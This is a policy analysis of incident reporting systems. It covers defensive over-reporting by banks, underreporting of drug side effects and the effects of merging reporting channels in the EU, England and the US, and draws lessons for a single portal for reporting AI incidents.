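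In this model, help from the authority gives a firm little extra incentive to report. The authority uses reports to warn other firms, so they benefit while the reporting firm bears the cost. Even so, the case for a reporting law is stronger when breaches spread easily and the authority is good at passing on lessons. Both conditions could apply to AI, because many firms build on the same few models, but Laube and Böhme found no empirical evidence that authorities are good at passing on lessons.

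Reporters may need direct protection instead. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes evidence of low compliance even when reporting is mandatory, as it is for adverse reactions to vaccines. It suggests that reporting systems may work better for risks that reporters share an interest in revealing, or when the law offers a safe harbour, a promise not to punish reporters who meet certain conditions.

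*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) adds that fear of exposing intellectual property can lead to underreporting. It points to EU aviation law, which combines compulsory reporting with non-punitive treatment of reporters and removal of identifying details. Either a single portal or separate channels could adopt such rules.

### When firms report too much

Laube and Böhme assume that nobody reports breaches that never happened, though they acknowledge that firms have over-reported under other notification laws. American banks, for example, have had to file a suspicious activity report since 1996 when a transaction looks like money laundering. They have a reason to over-report, because regulators may fine a bank for failing to report a case but not for reporting an innocent customer.

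*A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) models the result. A bank pays to monitor a transaction, receives an imperfect signal of whether it is suspicious, and then decides whether to report it. The government sees only whether a report exists, not how suspicious the bank was, and chooses how hard to investigate. The bank reports only suspicious transactions when fines are moderate, but it reports everything when fines are very high, and the reports then no longer help the government choose whom to investigate. As fines increase, prosecutions therefore rise at first and then fall.

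The bank starts to report unsuspicious transactions once

fine × chance that the transaction is money laundering after all × chance that the government finds out > cost of filing

Suppose the two chances are 1 per cent and 10 per cent and a report costs $1,000 to file (again, illustrative figures). The bank stays selective as long as the fine is below $1 million. If a portal halves the cost of filing, that limit drops to $500,000. A fine of $750,000, which would have left the bank selective before the merger, would now lead it to file many defensive reports.

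A government that makes filing easier should therefore consider lowering its fines. Takáts also proposes a temporary safe harbour for banks that report well, and a fee for each report, which the government could return to the industry as a whole. The fee would add to the administrative burdens that governments usually try to reduce, though Moynihan and colleagues accept that burdens can serve legitimate purposes.

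The number of enforcers also matters. Takáts reports that after a criminal case against AmSouth Bank, banks worried that too many bodies could fine them. A single portal would not reduce the number of enforcers, and it could make each of them better informed.

The American evidence is consistent with the theory but doesn't prove it. The Treasury agency that receives the reports imposed $0.1 million in fines in 2002 and $35 million in 2004. Banks' annual filings grew by about 20,000 a year before 2001 and about 45,000 a year afterwards, but money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. Prosecutors' priorities may also have changed after the September 2001 attacks, and comparing national trends can't separate that explanation from the theory.

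Evidence from Italy is more detailed but mixed. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared banks' reports before and after inspections. Inspections led banks to file more reports, and the increase was not limited to low-quality ones.

dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022), in *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?*, studied 2009 to 2012, just after Italy had asked banks to rely more on their own judgement of risk. They conclude that false alarms probably increased, but also that banks missed fewer real cases. Gara and colleagues' finding deserves more weight on the effect of enforcement, because they had data on the quality of reports, whereas dalla Pellegrina and colleagues inferred the decline in missed cases from their theoretical model. Even on the latter's account, defensive reporting may have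 improved coverage.

American reports also retain some value. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) shows that filings rose from 4.3 million in 2022 to 4.8 million in 2025. In 2025, 11.7 per cent of new criminal investigations by the US tax authority originated from a bank secrecy filing, usually a suspicious activity report, and 88.6 per cent had a main subject who already appeared in such filings. Takáts's model treats a report as a simple flag, but investigators also search the archive once they have a suspect. An AI authority with a good searchable archive could likewise tolerate more weak reports.

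American regulators are nevertheless moving in the direction that Takáts recommended. In October 2025 they issued guidance to help banks cut unnecessary filings, according to JD Supra's *FinCEN Clarifies Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements*. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) describes proposals to focus enforcement on "significant or systemic" failures. However, Thomson Reuters, which sells compliance software, expects AI agents to cause a surge in suspicious activity reports. The same tools could draft AI incident reports, and might save reporters more work than a portal would.

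The theory applies less well to AI developers because banks report their customers, while developers report themselves. A developer that reports a serious incident risks lawsuits and bad publicity, so it is unlikely to file many such reports as a precaution. Reporting trivial incidents carries less risk, and over-notification under the GDPR suggests that firms will sometimes report their own minor failures defensively. A hospital that reports a supplier's triage tool is in much the same position as a bank that reports a customer. If developers and users of AI systems both faced fines for not reporting, a portal would probably receive more defensive reports from users.

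## Why do most drug side effects go unreported, and what has raised reporting?

Regulators depend on other people to tell them when a medicine causes harm. In spontaneous reporting, a doctor, pharmacist, patient or drug company that suspects a side effect (which specialists call an adverse drug reaction) reports it to the regulator or a national centre, without having to prove that the drug caused it. Staff there then look for patterns, such as the same unusual rash in several people who have just started the same drug. Trials before approval often miss rare side effects, and spontaneous reports are among the best ways to find them.

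Drug side effects can go unreported at the same steps as AI incidents, from noticing the harm to deciding to file, and researchers have studied this underreporting for fifty years. However, health workers usually report voluntarily and about someone else's product, whereas AI providers will be legally required to report their own failures. In the best trial of an easier reporting channel, reports rose by almost three quarters, but most of the additional reports were about non-serious reactions.

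### How many reactions go missing?

To measure underreporting, researchers need a better count of reactions than the regulator has. In England, for example, they have sent questionnaires to doctors whose patients received newly marketed drugs, asking which suspected reactions the doctors saw and which of those they reported. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, gathered 37 studies from 12 countries that used various kinds of intensive search, and compared the reactions found in each study with those reported. The median underreporting rate was 94 per cent. The middle half of the results ran from 82 to 98 per cent, so the share of reactions reported varied ninefold within that range, from 2 to 18 per cent. Underreporting was about as high in general practices as in hospitals.

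Serious reactions were reported more often in some settings than in others. In five of the ten general practice studies, the median underreporting rate was 95 per cent for all reactions and 80 per cent for the more serious or severe ones. In five of the eight hospital studies, the corresponding rate for serious reactions was still 95 per cent. Another 19 studies each looked at a specific serious reaction to a specific drug, and their median was 85 per cent.

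Even a life-threatening drug reaction can go almost entirely unreported. Toxic epidermal necrolysis causes large areas of skin to die and peel away. Canada had 674 episodes over six years, but its national monitoring programme received reports of only 4 per cent of them (Aung, Walker and colleagues, 2022, *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*). The same paper cites an Australian hospital where staff had reported the reactions of 72 per cent of 81 patients with severe skin reactions. One hospital may not be typical, but its record suggests that doctors can report such cases if local practice encourages it.

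Newer estimates are no better, and they show how much the figure depends on what researchers count. Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues (2022), in *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs*, studied two eye drops made by their employer. Between 2017 and 2022, the company sold about 195 million daily doses of its glaucoma drops and received reports of 75 reactions. When it followed 246 patients in Peru by telephone for 60 days, they described 94 reactions. Adjusted for the number of doses, spontaneous reporting had caught about one reaction in 16,600.

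This comparison is rough because the telephone sample was small and people don't use every dose they buy. All the reactions that patients described by telephone were mild, and four in five were eye irritation, which the product information already mentioned. A quarter of the spontaneous reports described something the product information did not mention, compared with 3 per cent of the reactions found by telephone. Spontaneous reporting therefore seems to miss nearly all the familiar reactions but capture a larger share of the unlisted ones, which are more informative. The same could be true of AI incidents. If so, an overall coverage figure would be of little use without knowing which kinds of incident were missing.

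In Ho, a municipality in Ghana, most of the suspected drug reactions missing from national records had been reported locally. Buabeng, Dsane-Aidoo and colleagues (2023), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, searched local records for 2015 to 2019 and found more than 1,200 suspected reactions, of which about 3 per cent had reached the national centre. Nearly all the others had reached the municipal health office, which never forwarded them. These came from public programmes such as school deworming, so many were probably mild. But if the office had forwarded them, the municipality would have met the World Health Organization's target of 200 reports per million people in every year studied.

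A single entry point would help a great deal in a case like this, because reports would no longer depend on a local office forwarding them. It would not recover reactions that nobody wrote down, which the researchers could not count. Only 44 per cent of the health workers they interviewed knew the reporting system and the route reports take through it, and 12 per cent knew the deadlines.

### Inman's "seven deadly sins"

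In 1976 William Inman, a British drug-safety specialist, proposed a list of reasons why doctors do not report side effects, which became known as the "seven deadly sins". They included complacency (the belief that only safe drugs reach the market), diffidence (the fear of looking foolish for reporting a mere suspicion), indifference (the feeling that one case adds nothing to medical knowledge), ignorance, lethargy and fear of legal trouble. Inman also suspected that some doctors were saving interesting cases to publish themselves, felt guilty about the treatment they had given, or wanted payment.

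Those are already more than seven reasons. Inman revised the list twice, and later researchers added others, such as insecurity, the belief that nobody can really tell whether the drug caused the side effect.

In 2009, López-González and colleagues tested the list against published surveys. According to Aung and colleagues' summary of the results, ignorance appeared in 95 per cent of the studies, lethargy in 77, diffidence in 72, indifference and insecurity in 67 each, complacency in 47 and fear in 24. Some of the same researchers reviewed 65 newer studies from 36 countries in García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023), *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*. The table gives their figures for the main reasons. The last column is a judgement about what a simpler channel could do, based on how they define each reason.

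| Reason | Share of studies that mention it | Average share of respondents who give it | Could a simpler channel remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance of what, how or where to report | 86% | 38% | Partly |
| Lethargy, including lack of time | 85% | 33% | Partly |
| Complacency | 46% | 29% | No |
| Diffidence | 45% | 27% | Hardly |
| Insecurity about the cause | 34% | 34% | No |
| No form to hand | 34% | 37% | Yes |
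| Legal fears | 29% | 20% | No |
| Indifference | 28% | 24% | No |
| Wish for payment | 22% | 22% | No |
| Belief that reporting is not one's job | 18% | 21% | No |
| Lack of feedback | 9% | 29% | Not by itself |

García-Abeijon and colleagues conclude that little has changed since 2009. The shares for ignorance, lethargy and complacency did change little, but those for diffidence, indifference and insecurity all fell by more than a third. Doctors may have become more confident. The falls may also reflect where the studies were done, because the earlier ones were mostly European and the later ones mostly Asian and African.

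A better channel could completely remove only one of these reasons, the lack of a form. The two most common reasons each mix problems that a portal can fix with problems it can't. "Ignorance" covers both a nurse who doesn't know where to send a report and one who doesn't realise that a drug caused a patient's rash. "Lethargy" covers a doctor who has no time, one who would report if it were easier, and one who isn't interested. The surveys therefore can't show how many missing reports a portal would recover. They may also overstate lack of time, since it is a more respectable excuse than lack of interest, and none of the 65 studies described the people who did not answer.

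The first column partly reflects what researchers chose to ask. Only six studies covered feedback, but in those studies an average of 29 per cent of respondents gave lack of feedback as a reason for not reporting, more than cited legal fears. A portal would not fix this problem if the authority running it never replied to reports.

Doctors sometimes have good reason not to report a side effect. In one survey cited by Aung and colleagues, 76 per cent of physicians gave as a reason for not reporting that the reaction was already well known, 71 per cent that it was too trivial and 66 per cent that they were unsure of the cause. They were most likely to report serious, previously unknown reactions to a new drug, at 81 per cent. A regulator might be content if doctors reliably did so, but most serious reactions still go unreported. Doubt about the cause is also normal when a reaction is new, so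 doctors who wait until they are sure will withhold the early reports that the centre most needs.

AI firms and hospitals will have similar doubts about what caused an incident. A good form could state clearly that suspicion is enough to report, but only people who open the form would see this.

### Patients have different reasons

EU legislation that took effect in 2012 gave patients a right to report suspected reactions directly. Patients still submitted only about 9 per cent of all reports in 2014, according to *Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients* (Costa, Abeijon and colleagues, 2023). The paper found only 13 studies of why patients don't report. Ignorance was a factor in ten of them, affecting 11 to 73 per cent of respondents. It included not recognising a reaction and not knowing that patients could report one. Complacency was a factor in six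 studies (15 to 36 per cent of respondents), as was lethargy (4 to 17 per cent).

Few patients get far enough to find out how long the form is, so effort seems to deter fewer patients than professionals. Publicity for a channel may therefore matter more for patients than its design, particularly for those with less schooling. In all three studies that found education made a difference, people with less schooling were less likely to report.

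*Factors that influence patient and public adverse drug reaction reporting* (Shafei, Mekki and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 26 studies from 14 countries. It found that some people thought reporting was a doctor's job, some felt unqualified to judge, and some had raised concerns with doctors who did not take them seriously. A direct route to the regulator lets patients bypass an unhelpful doctor, but it doesn't give them confidence that the complaint is worth making. The decision about who should have access to an AI channel also depends partly on how useful patients' reports are compared with those from professionals.

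### Training, payment and feedback

Training can address doubt, complacency and indifference directly. Some of the largest trials took place in northern Portugal. *An educational intervention to improve physician reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Figueiras, Herdeiro and colleagues, 2006) describes a trial covering all the region's National Health System physicians, in which educators visited doctors in 2004. The researchers assigned doctors to the visited or comparison group by area, which made visited doctors less likely to pass on the lesson to colleagues in the comparison group, and followed reporting for 13 to 16 months.

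A second Portuguese trial, *Strategies to increase the sensitivity of pharmacovigilance in Portugal* (2011), tested cheaper methods on pharmacists. The researchers trained 261 of them by telephone and 103 in workshops, and compared them with 1,103 who received neither. They wanted better reports as well as more of them, so they also recorded whether the reactions were severe and unexpected. The trial's registration, *Improving adverse drug reaction reporting through workshops and telephone education in Portugal* (ISRCTN), includes the hypothesis that the effect could last more than a year. In Spain, *Effect of An Educational Intervention to Improve Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting* (Lopez-Gonzalez, Herdeiro and colleagues, 2015) describes a trial with physicians, run partly to find out how long the benefit of training lasts.

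García-Abeijon and colleagues conclude that educational sessions raise reporting but that the gain shrinks over time, so they recommend repeating the sessions. Shafei and colleagues similarly conclude from two other reviews that many kinds of intervention can work, but that there is little evidence that reporting stays higher once they stop.

Efforts to raise reporting vary widely in their effect. *Adverse drug reaction reporting with the Med Safety app in Uganda* (Kiguba, Ndagije and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier trials in richer countries. An educational programme in Spain doubled reporting, and reminders in Sweden multiplied it by 1.5. Combining several methods has increased reporting by up to 14 times, though an increase that large usually requires a very low starting rate.

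*Improving adverse drug event reporting by healthcare professionals* (Shalviri, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2024) gives a more cautious figure. This review for Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence, found that education together with reminder cards and report forms roughly tripled reporting, but the reviewers rated the certainty of this evidence as low. All the studies they included recruited hospital staff, according to *Educational Interventions Improve Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting*, a summary for American family doctors. The summary also lists uncertainty over who is responsible for reporting as a barrier. AI incident reporting has the same problem, because an AI provider and a hospital may each assume that the other has filed a report.

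The evidence on payment and feedback is weaker. García-Abeijon and colleagues say that financial incentives have raised reporting, and the share of studies in which professionals mention money as a reason has risen since 2009 from 11 to about 22 per cent. A fee for each report could also attract weak reports, for much the same reason that heavy fines do. The evidence for feedback comes mainly from surveys in which health workers say that a personal reply motivates them to report. Surveys are weaker evidence than a trial, but the effect is plausible, since someone who hears nothing back has little reason to believe that the last report mattered.

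### Does an easier channel raise reporting by itself?

Health workers in many countries can now report side effects through a website, an app or patient-record software. According to Kiguba and colleagues, earlier research on web platforms and electronic records found increases in reporting of 1.5 to 5 times, and a pooled analysis found that reporting about doubled. Most of these studies were weak. *Effectiveness of interventions to improve adverse drug reaction reporting by healthcare professionals* (2020) rated most of its sources as low quality and called for better trials of electronic tools.

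In Australia, a reporting module built into pharmacy software increased pharmacists' reporting at first, but the gain shrank within a year. The module was still there, so ease of access alone was evidently not enough to sustain the increase.

Mobile apps have been tested more rigorously. WEB-RADR, a European project, developed a prototype app that regulators in Britain, the Netherlands and Croatia adopted in 2015 and 2016. Its successor, Med Safety, reached Burkina Faso and Zambia in 2017 and Uganda in 2020. In Uganda, Kiguba and colleagues randomly assigned 382 health facilities that treated people with HIV to two groups, and analysed the 367 that received the training. Staff in both groups received posters, brochures, six months of reminders and face-to-face lessons on reporting. Both groups could use paper and web forms, but only one was also taught to use the app.

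This design comes unusually close to isolating the channel's effect. But the app went to people who had just learned why and what to report, so the trial can't show whether it would increase reporting among untrained staff. Staff also knew which group they were in, and the app's novelty may have drawn some extra attention to reporting.

| Reports per 100,000 patient-months | Without app | With app | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
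|---|---|---|---|
| All reactions | 5.9 | 10.6 | 1.73 (1.26–2.37) |
| Not serious | 3.2 | 6.5 | 1.97 (1.51–2.59) |
| Serious | 3.2 | 4.0 | 1.22 (0.83–1.78) |

The researchers removed duplicate reports before the analysis and found that reporting rose by 73 per cent overall. About four fifths of the increase came from reactions that were not serious. For serious reactions, the result is compatible with anything from a modest fall to a rise of more than three quarters, so the trial does not settle the most important question, which is whether reporting of serious reactions increased.

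Kiguba and colleagues suggest that health workers tend to report serious reactions whatever the reporting method. That is hard to reconcile with Hazell and Shakir's finding that most serious reactions go unreported. Perhaps paperwork was not what stopped those reports. Zakumumpa, Ndagije and colleagues (2025) later interviewed health workers at Ugandan HIV clinics for *Understanding causes of incomplete reports of adverse drug reactions*, and some said they feared that a report would invite scrutiny of their clinical decisions. A serious reaction seems more likely than a mild one to bring such scrutiny, and an app does not reduce it.

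The Ugandan result also fits Laube and Böhme's model of breach reporting, in which easier paperwork mainly increases reports of minor events, but the result doesn't prove that fear was the cause.

The app's benefit lasted longer than the Australian software's. Facilities with the app reported at 2.5 times the rate of the others during the first six months, when staff still received reminders, and at 2.0 times in the next six months. Among facilities with two full years of data, the ratio was 2.7 in the first year and 3.4 in the second. But the ratio over the whole follow-up, which lasted about three years for a typical facility, was only 1.73. The gap may have narrowed in the third year, but the yearly figures cover only 297 of the facilities and all have wide margins of error.

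A 73 per cent increase would also leave most reactions unreported, because so few reach the regulator now. A system that receives 6 per cent of reactions, Hazell and Shakir's median, would then receive about 10 per cent. Even with the app, training and reminders, only 48 per cent of facilities in Uganda filed at least one report during the trial, compared with 40 per cent of those without the app.

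The effect was far larger in a four-month trial in Laos with 65 health workers, where a hospital with an app reported side effects at more than ten times the rate of a hospital without it. Because each group had only one hospital, other differences between the two could explain the result, so the Ugandan estimate deserves much more weight. Kiguba is now leading a project to bring the app into wider use, funded by the Medical Research Foundation's *An app to improve the reporting of drug-related side effects* award.

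None of these trials merged several authorities' channels. The app added another way to report to a single national centre, so its trial is evidence about making reporting easier and only indirectly about unification. Health services that have combined their reporting systems are a closer comparison.

### What happened to completeness?

To judge whether a drug caused a reaction, an assessor needs to know at least when the patient took it and when the symptoms began. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden, which maintains the global database of drug reaction reports, developed a score called vigiGrade to measure whether reports contain such information. According to Aung and colleagues, it covers the drug, the dose, the time from first taking the drug to the reaction, the reason for treatment, the outcome, the patient's age and sex, the country, the reporter's occupation, the type of report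 and any free-text comments. A report loses points for each missing item, and more for some items than for others.

The score measures only completeness. A report can get full marks even if the patient started the drug after the reaction began, which would rule the drug out as the cause. Aung and colleagues consider the score too complex for routine use outside research. An AI authority that adopted a similar score would learn which fields firms leave blank, but it would still need people to check whether the answers made sense.

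The completeness of reports varies widely between countries. In Japan, 76 per cent of more than 8,000 reports from medical institutions counted as well documented under vigiGrade, but assessors could not determine the time to onset in 15 per cent. In Catalonia, the time to onset was missing from 17.5 per cent of 824 reports on serious reactions. Studies using other criteria have often rated reports lower. Only 4.4 per cent of 999 Brazilian reports contained enough information to assess causality, and reports of severe reactions were no more complete than the rest. It's hard to say whether Japanese doctors write better reports or Brazilian researchers applied stricter criteria.

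Kiguba and colleagues did not establish whether the app made reports more or less complete. They reviewed a sample of the serious reports. Most met the World Health Organization's minimum of an identifiable patient, drug, reaction and reporter, but many lacked the date of onset, the outcome or the treatment start date. They warn that digital tools could produce large volumes of data that regulators can hardly use.

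Zakumumpa and colleagues describe a similar pattern across Uganda, where health workers can also report by WhatsApp, email and a free telephone line. The new routes brought in more reports, but incomplete ones remained common, most often missing the date the side effect began. To find out why, the researchers interviewed 42 health workers and held group discussions with 56 patients.

Many of the causes arose well before anyone started a report. Some patients saw a clinician only every six months and could not remember when their symptoms had started. Some did not mention taking herbal medicines, and others played down side effects because they feared losing a treatment they valued. Clinics were crowded and short of laboratory supplies. Some clinicians felt they already knew the drug's side effects and could manage them without telling the regulator.

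If a portal rejected reports without an onset date, a clinician whose patient could not remember the date would have to guess or give up. The authority would then receive either a complete report with a date that may be wrong or no report.

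## What happened when health reporting systems were merged?

The European Union, England and the United States have each merged health reporting systems since 2017. The number of reports rose in the EU and England, but other changes at the same time probably explain most of both increases. England's new service receives reports much sooner than the old one did, but more of them lack basic facts. The American merger combined the regulator's databases but left companies' reporting channels largely unchanged.

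### One European database for drug companies

EudraVigilance is the EU's database of suspected drug reactions. Before 22 November 2017, drug companies also had to send reports separately to national regulators. They now file once, in EudraVigilance, and the system forwards each report to the national regulator concerned. It forwarded 344,962 reports in 2018, according to the European Medicines Agency's *2018 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2019). Only companies use this single entry point, while doctors and patients still report to a company or a national regulator.

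EudraVigilance received about 2 million reports in 2018, 37 per cent more than in 2017. Reports from the European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) rose by 89 per cent. However, reporting non-serious reactions from this area, previously voluntary, became mandatory for companies and national regulators on the same day as the merger.

The agency attributes the increase mainly to this new duty, and the figures support that. The new system received 647,192 non-serious reports in its first year, according to the European Medicines Agency's *What's new in Pharmacovigilance* (2018), while the annual total of all reports rose by about 540,000. Reporting was also growing before the merger. Reports rose 19 per cent in 2017, according to Applied Clinical Trials, and the old system ran for almost 11 months of that year.

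Reports of serious reactions are a better test of the merger, because their channel changed but the duty to report them did not. Candore, Monzon and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Mandatory Reporting of Non‑Serious Safety Reports to EudraVigilance*, counted both kinds of report for more than five years before the change and 19 months after it. Dividing their totals by the length of each period gives these monthly averages for the European Economic Area:

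| Reports per month | July 2012 to November 2017 | November 2017 to June 2019 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | 12,800 | 15,100 | +18% |
| Non-serious | 4,300 | 24,200 | 5.6 times as many |
| All | 17,100 | 39,300 | 2.3 times as many |

Non-serious reports account for about nine tenths of the increase. Serious reports rose by 18 per cent, but even that probably overstates the merger's effect. The midpoints of the two periods are three and a half years apart, so ordinary growth of about 5 per cent a year would have produced the same rise.

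The increase in non-serious reports doesn't prove that more people reported side effects, either. Before the change, some countries already sent EudraVigilance many of their non-serious reports and others sent few. Afterwards, non-serious reports made up about 60 per cent of the total in most countries. Many of the new reports may therefore be of a kind that companies and national regulators used to keep in their own files, as the municipal health office in Ghana did. Europe as a whole may have gained much less information than the central database did.

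The merger was also unlikely to produce many more serious reports, because it changed only the last step, in which companies report to the regulator. A company can't report a reaction that no doctor or patient has told it about. An AI provider would often be in the same position, relying on the hospital or customer that noticed the harm to tell it.

### Were the extra reports useful?

Regulators use statistics to search databases of this size. For each pair of a drug and a reaction, the European Medicines Agency calculates a reporting odds ratio:

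reporting odds ratio = (a / b) / (c / d)

Here *a* is the number of reports on the drug that mention the reaction and *b* the number that don't, while *c* and *d* are the same counts for all other drugs. A ratio well above one means the reaction is reported unusually often with that drug. The agency flags the pair if the lower end of the ratio's 95 per cent confidence interval exceeds one in at least one region of the world. The reaction must also be on a list of important medical events, and the pair must have at least five reports, or three for drugs under additional monitoring.

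Candore and colleagues ran this search with serious reports alone and then with all reports. Adding the non-serious ones created 5,981 flags and removed 1,337, a net increase of 5.5 per cent. Flags can disappear because non-serious reports also enter the ratio. If a drug has many reports of headaches, a smaller share of its reports will mention liver damage. Etanercept, an arthritis drug, lost 148 flags, more than any other substance.

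More data can create flags even if the data contain no information, so as a control, the researchers also paired the drugs and reactions from the non-serious reports at random. Adding these meaningless reports still increased the number of flags by 4.4 per cent.

The real reports contained some information. The search found 11.2 per cent of a reference list of known reactions with them and 10.8 per cent without them, while the share of flags that matched a known reaction stayed at 13.6 per cent. The shuffled reports raised the share of reactions found only to 10.9 per cent and lowered the share of matching flags to 13.5 per cent.

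A gain of 0.4 percentage points is small, given that it took more than five times as many non-serious reports. Those reports may also help assessors decide whether a flag deserves attention, but Candore and colleagues did not study this. An AI authority would probably learn less from non-serious reports at first, because it would rarely have five about the same fault in the same system. Its staff would have to read them individually.

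### Completeness, duplicates and breakdowns

It is harder to tell whether the merger made reports more complete. Christ, Dubrall and colleagues (2026) note in *Vigi4Eudra-score* that EudraVigilance has no built-in measure of completeness like the one in the global database, so they adapted that measure. *Factors associated with the completeness of information provided* applied an adapted score to more than 230,000 German reports and found that the relationship between completeness and year of receipt differed between physicians, pharmacists and consumers.

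A change in who reports could therefore shift the average even if nobody wrote better or worse reports. In Candore and colleagues' data, reports from patients alone rose from 16 to 29 per cent of the total. For the drugs it examined, *The Importance of Direct Patient Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* found no such increase linked to the new duty, so the shift may vary between drugs.

The merger also created a new source of duplicates. Companies gained access to reports in the database and downloaded 14.2 million of them in 2018. Some companies edited reports and submitted the "improved" versions with no new facts from the original reporter. Regulators told them to stop, according to Citeline's *Pharma's Well-Intentioned 'Improvements' To ICSRs Causing Problems In EudraVigilance*.

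The European Medicines Agency's staff assessed 72,655 pairs of suspected duplicates in 2016, 275,020 in 2017 and 177,811 in 2018. The 2017 peak may partly reflect data cleaning before the new database launched. Companies complained that the new database made them waste time going through hundreds of reports, according to Pink Sheet's *Pharma Frustrated With Revamped EudraVigilance Database*.

A single channel can also fail for everyone at once. EudraVigilance's gateway was available 99.3 per cent of the time in 2018, above the required 98 per cent, but only 96.1 per cent in October, which meant more than a day of unplanned downtime that month. A change to the login system in July had caused access problems for a significant number of users. An AI portal that takes reports with a 24-hour deadline would need a backup, even if only a telephone line.

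### England's new patient safety service

Health workers in England record patient safety incidents, such as a wrong dose or a fall, mostly in their own organisation's software. Organisations used to upload these records to a national database, the National Reporting and Learning System (NRLS), while a separate system, StEIS, held serious incidents. The Learn from Patient Safety Events service (LFPSE) began to take over from the NRLS in July 2021 and had fully replaced it by July 2024. LFPSE is also meant to replace StEIS, but StEIS remains in use until a later version of LFPSE is ready, according to NHS England's *Overview of patient safety event recording systems*.

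In terms of the five degrees, this is a partial merger of channels that already led to the same recipient. Hospital trusts already had the main benefit of a single entry point, because recording a death or severe harm in the national system could also meet their duty to notify the Care Quality Commission, the care regulator. Most other recording is voluntary under both the old and new systems.

NHS England's *NRLS to LFPSE Transition Report (January 2021 to December 2024)* gives monthly counts for both systems. The NRLS received about 204,000 incidents a month between January 2021 and September 2023, before most organisations switched. LFPSE received about 250,000 a month in the second half of 2024, an increase of 22 per cent.

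But recording was already growing. The combined monthly count rose by 10 per cent between 2021 and 2022, when LFPSE received less than 2 per cent of incidents. At that rate, the total would have reached about 265,000 a month by late 2024 without a new system. This projection is rough, because the pandemic affected hospitals in 2021 and growth might have slowed anyway. Still, these figures are weak evidence that LFPSE caused the increase.

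The overlap between the systems also made it hard to tell whether reporting had fallen. Most organisations continued to use the NRLS after they had joined LFPSE, and NHS England doesn't yet know how often they recorded the same incident twice. The two systems together received 288,405 incidents in June 2024, the NRLS's last month. In August, LFPSE alone received 240,693, which was 17 per cent fewer. The total may have fallen only because hospitals stopped recording incidents twice.

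### Faster reports with more gaps

The mix of incidents changed much more than the total. The table compares the same two periods and leaves out incidents with no recorded degree of physical harm.

| Physical harm | NRLS, incidents per month | LFPSE, incidents per month | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 144,163 | 149,026 | +3% |
| Low | 52,780 | 68,544 | +30% |
| Moderate | 6,160 | 11,660 | +89% |
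| Severe | 642 | 1,199 | +87% |
| Fatal | 558 | 1,273 | +128% |

NHS England thinks it unlikely that patients suffered so much more harm. One possible explanation is that organisations used to check the degree of harm before uploading their records, whereas LFPSE receives records immediately. Staff unfamiliar with the new form may also choose the wrong grade, and some organisations may give less priority to recording harmless incidents. The types of organisation that report have also changed.

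The new service may have uncovered hundreds of deaths a month that the old one missed, but this remains an assumption until someone checks a sample of the records.

Reports arrived faster. The median time between an incident and its appearance in the NRLS was usually 18 to 32 days, while in LFPSE it has been zero days since November 2022.

Missing information became more common too. The NRLS had 114 incidents with no date of occurrence out of about 7.6 million. LFPSE had 29,862 out of about 3.1 million, and although most of these had an estimated date, NHS England has little confidence in the estimates. In LFPSE, 86,017 incidents, almost 3 per cent, had no code for the organisation involved, compared with 2,109 in the NRLS. Organisations can correct their records later, but an AI authority that wants fast reports should expect the same problem and plan to ask follow-up questions.

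The new form is also more complex. In MEG Support Tools' interview *Lucie Mussett*, NHS England's project lead explains that staff used to put unfamiliar incidents under "other", where analysts could overlook them. LFPSE therefore breaks an incident into parts, such as the medicines and devices involved, and each answer can lead to further questions. This should make reports more useful, but it also takes time. Patient Safety Learning's *LFPSE service correspondence with NHS England* shows that the charity raised staff concerns about how the service was developed and introduced.

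### Smaller organisations and lost statistics

LFPSE's designers wanted to make reporting easier for organisations outside hospitals. Anyone, including patients, can use its online form, whereas the NRLS relied mainly on hospitals with specialised software. General practices recorded 4,999 incidents in LFPSE between 2021 and 2024, compared with 1,029 in the NRLS. Yet only 35 per cent of practices had registered by December 2024, and fewer than half of those had recorded anything.

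Pharmacies submitted fewer records than before. Most used their own software and switched only when the NRLS closed in mid-2024, so the drop may be temporary. By December, 38 per cent had an LFPSE account, even though their contracts required them to connect. Small firms that use AI may behave similarly, and would need help joining a portal even if a law required them to use it.

The public could not follow the switch closely while it happened. NHS England published its last official NRLS statistics in October 2022 and resumed official publication only in April 2025. Monthly summaries covered the period up to June 2023, according to NHS England's *Patient safety data*. If reporting had collapsed at some hospitals during the switch, outsiders would have struggled to notice. An authority that merges AI channels could avoid this by publishing provisional figures from both systems until the old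 one closes.

### The American merger behind the forms

In March 2026 the FDA, which regulates drugs, medical devices, food and tobacco in the United States, launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS). The agency had been processing about 6 million reports a year in seven databases, at a cost of about $37 million a year. It planned to include all its product areas in AEMS by the end of May and expects the system to save about $120 million over five years.

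The merger mainly affects how the FDA stores, analyses and publishes reports. Companies' reporting duties are unchanged, as Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) points out. According to the FDA, drug makers can still either send data from their own systems through an electronic gateway or type reports into a web form called the Safety Reporting Portal. Device makers follow a separate electronic procedure, described in the FDA's *eMDR*. For vaccines, AEMS displays reports from a database that the FDA runs jointly with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

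AEMS is therefore not yet a single entry point for companies. The FDA takes 7 to 10 working days to activate a new Safety Reporting Portal account. A more unified channel could have a similar delay, which could use up all ten days that the EU AI Act allows for reporting a death.

The new system publishes reports almost immediately and makes them easier to search, which may affect what people report. The FDA hopes that greater transparency will encourage patients, health workers and other members of the public to send more complete reports. Morgan Lewis warns companies to expect more questions from campaigners and plaintiffs' lawyers. Both could be right, and publicity is one of the things that deter companies from filing.

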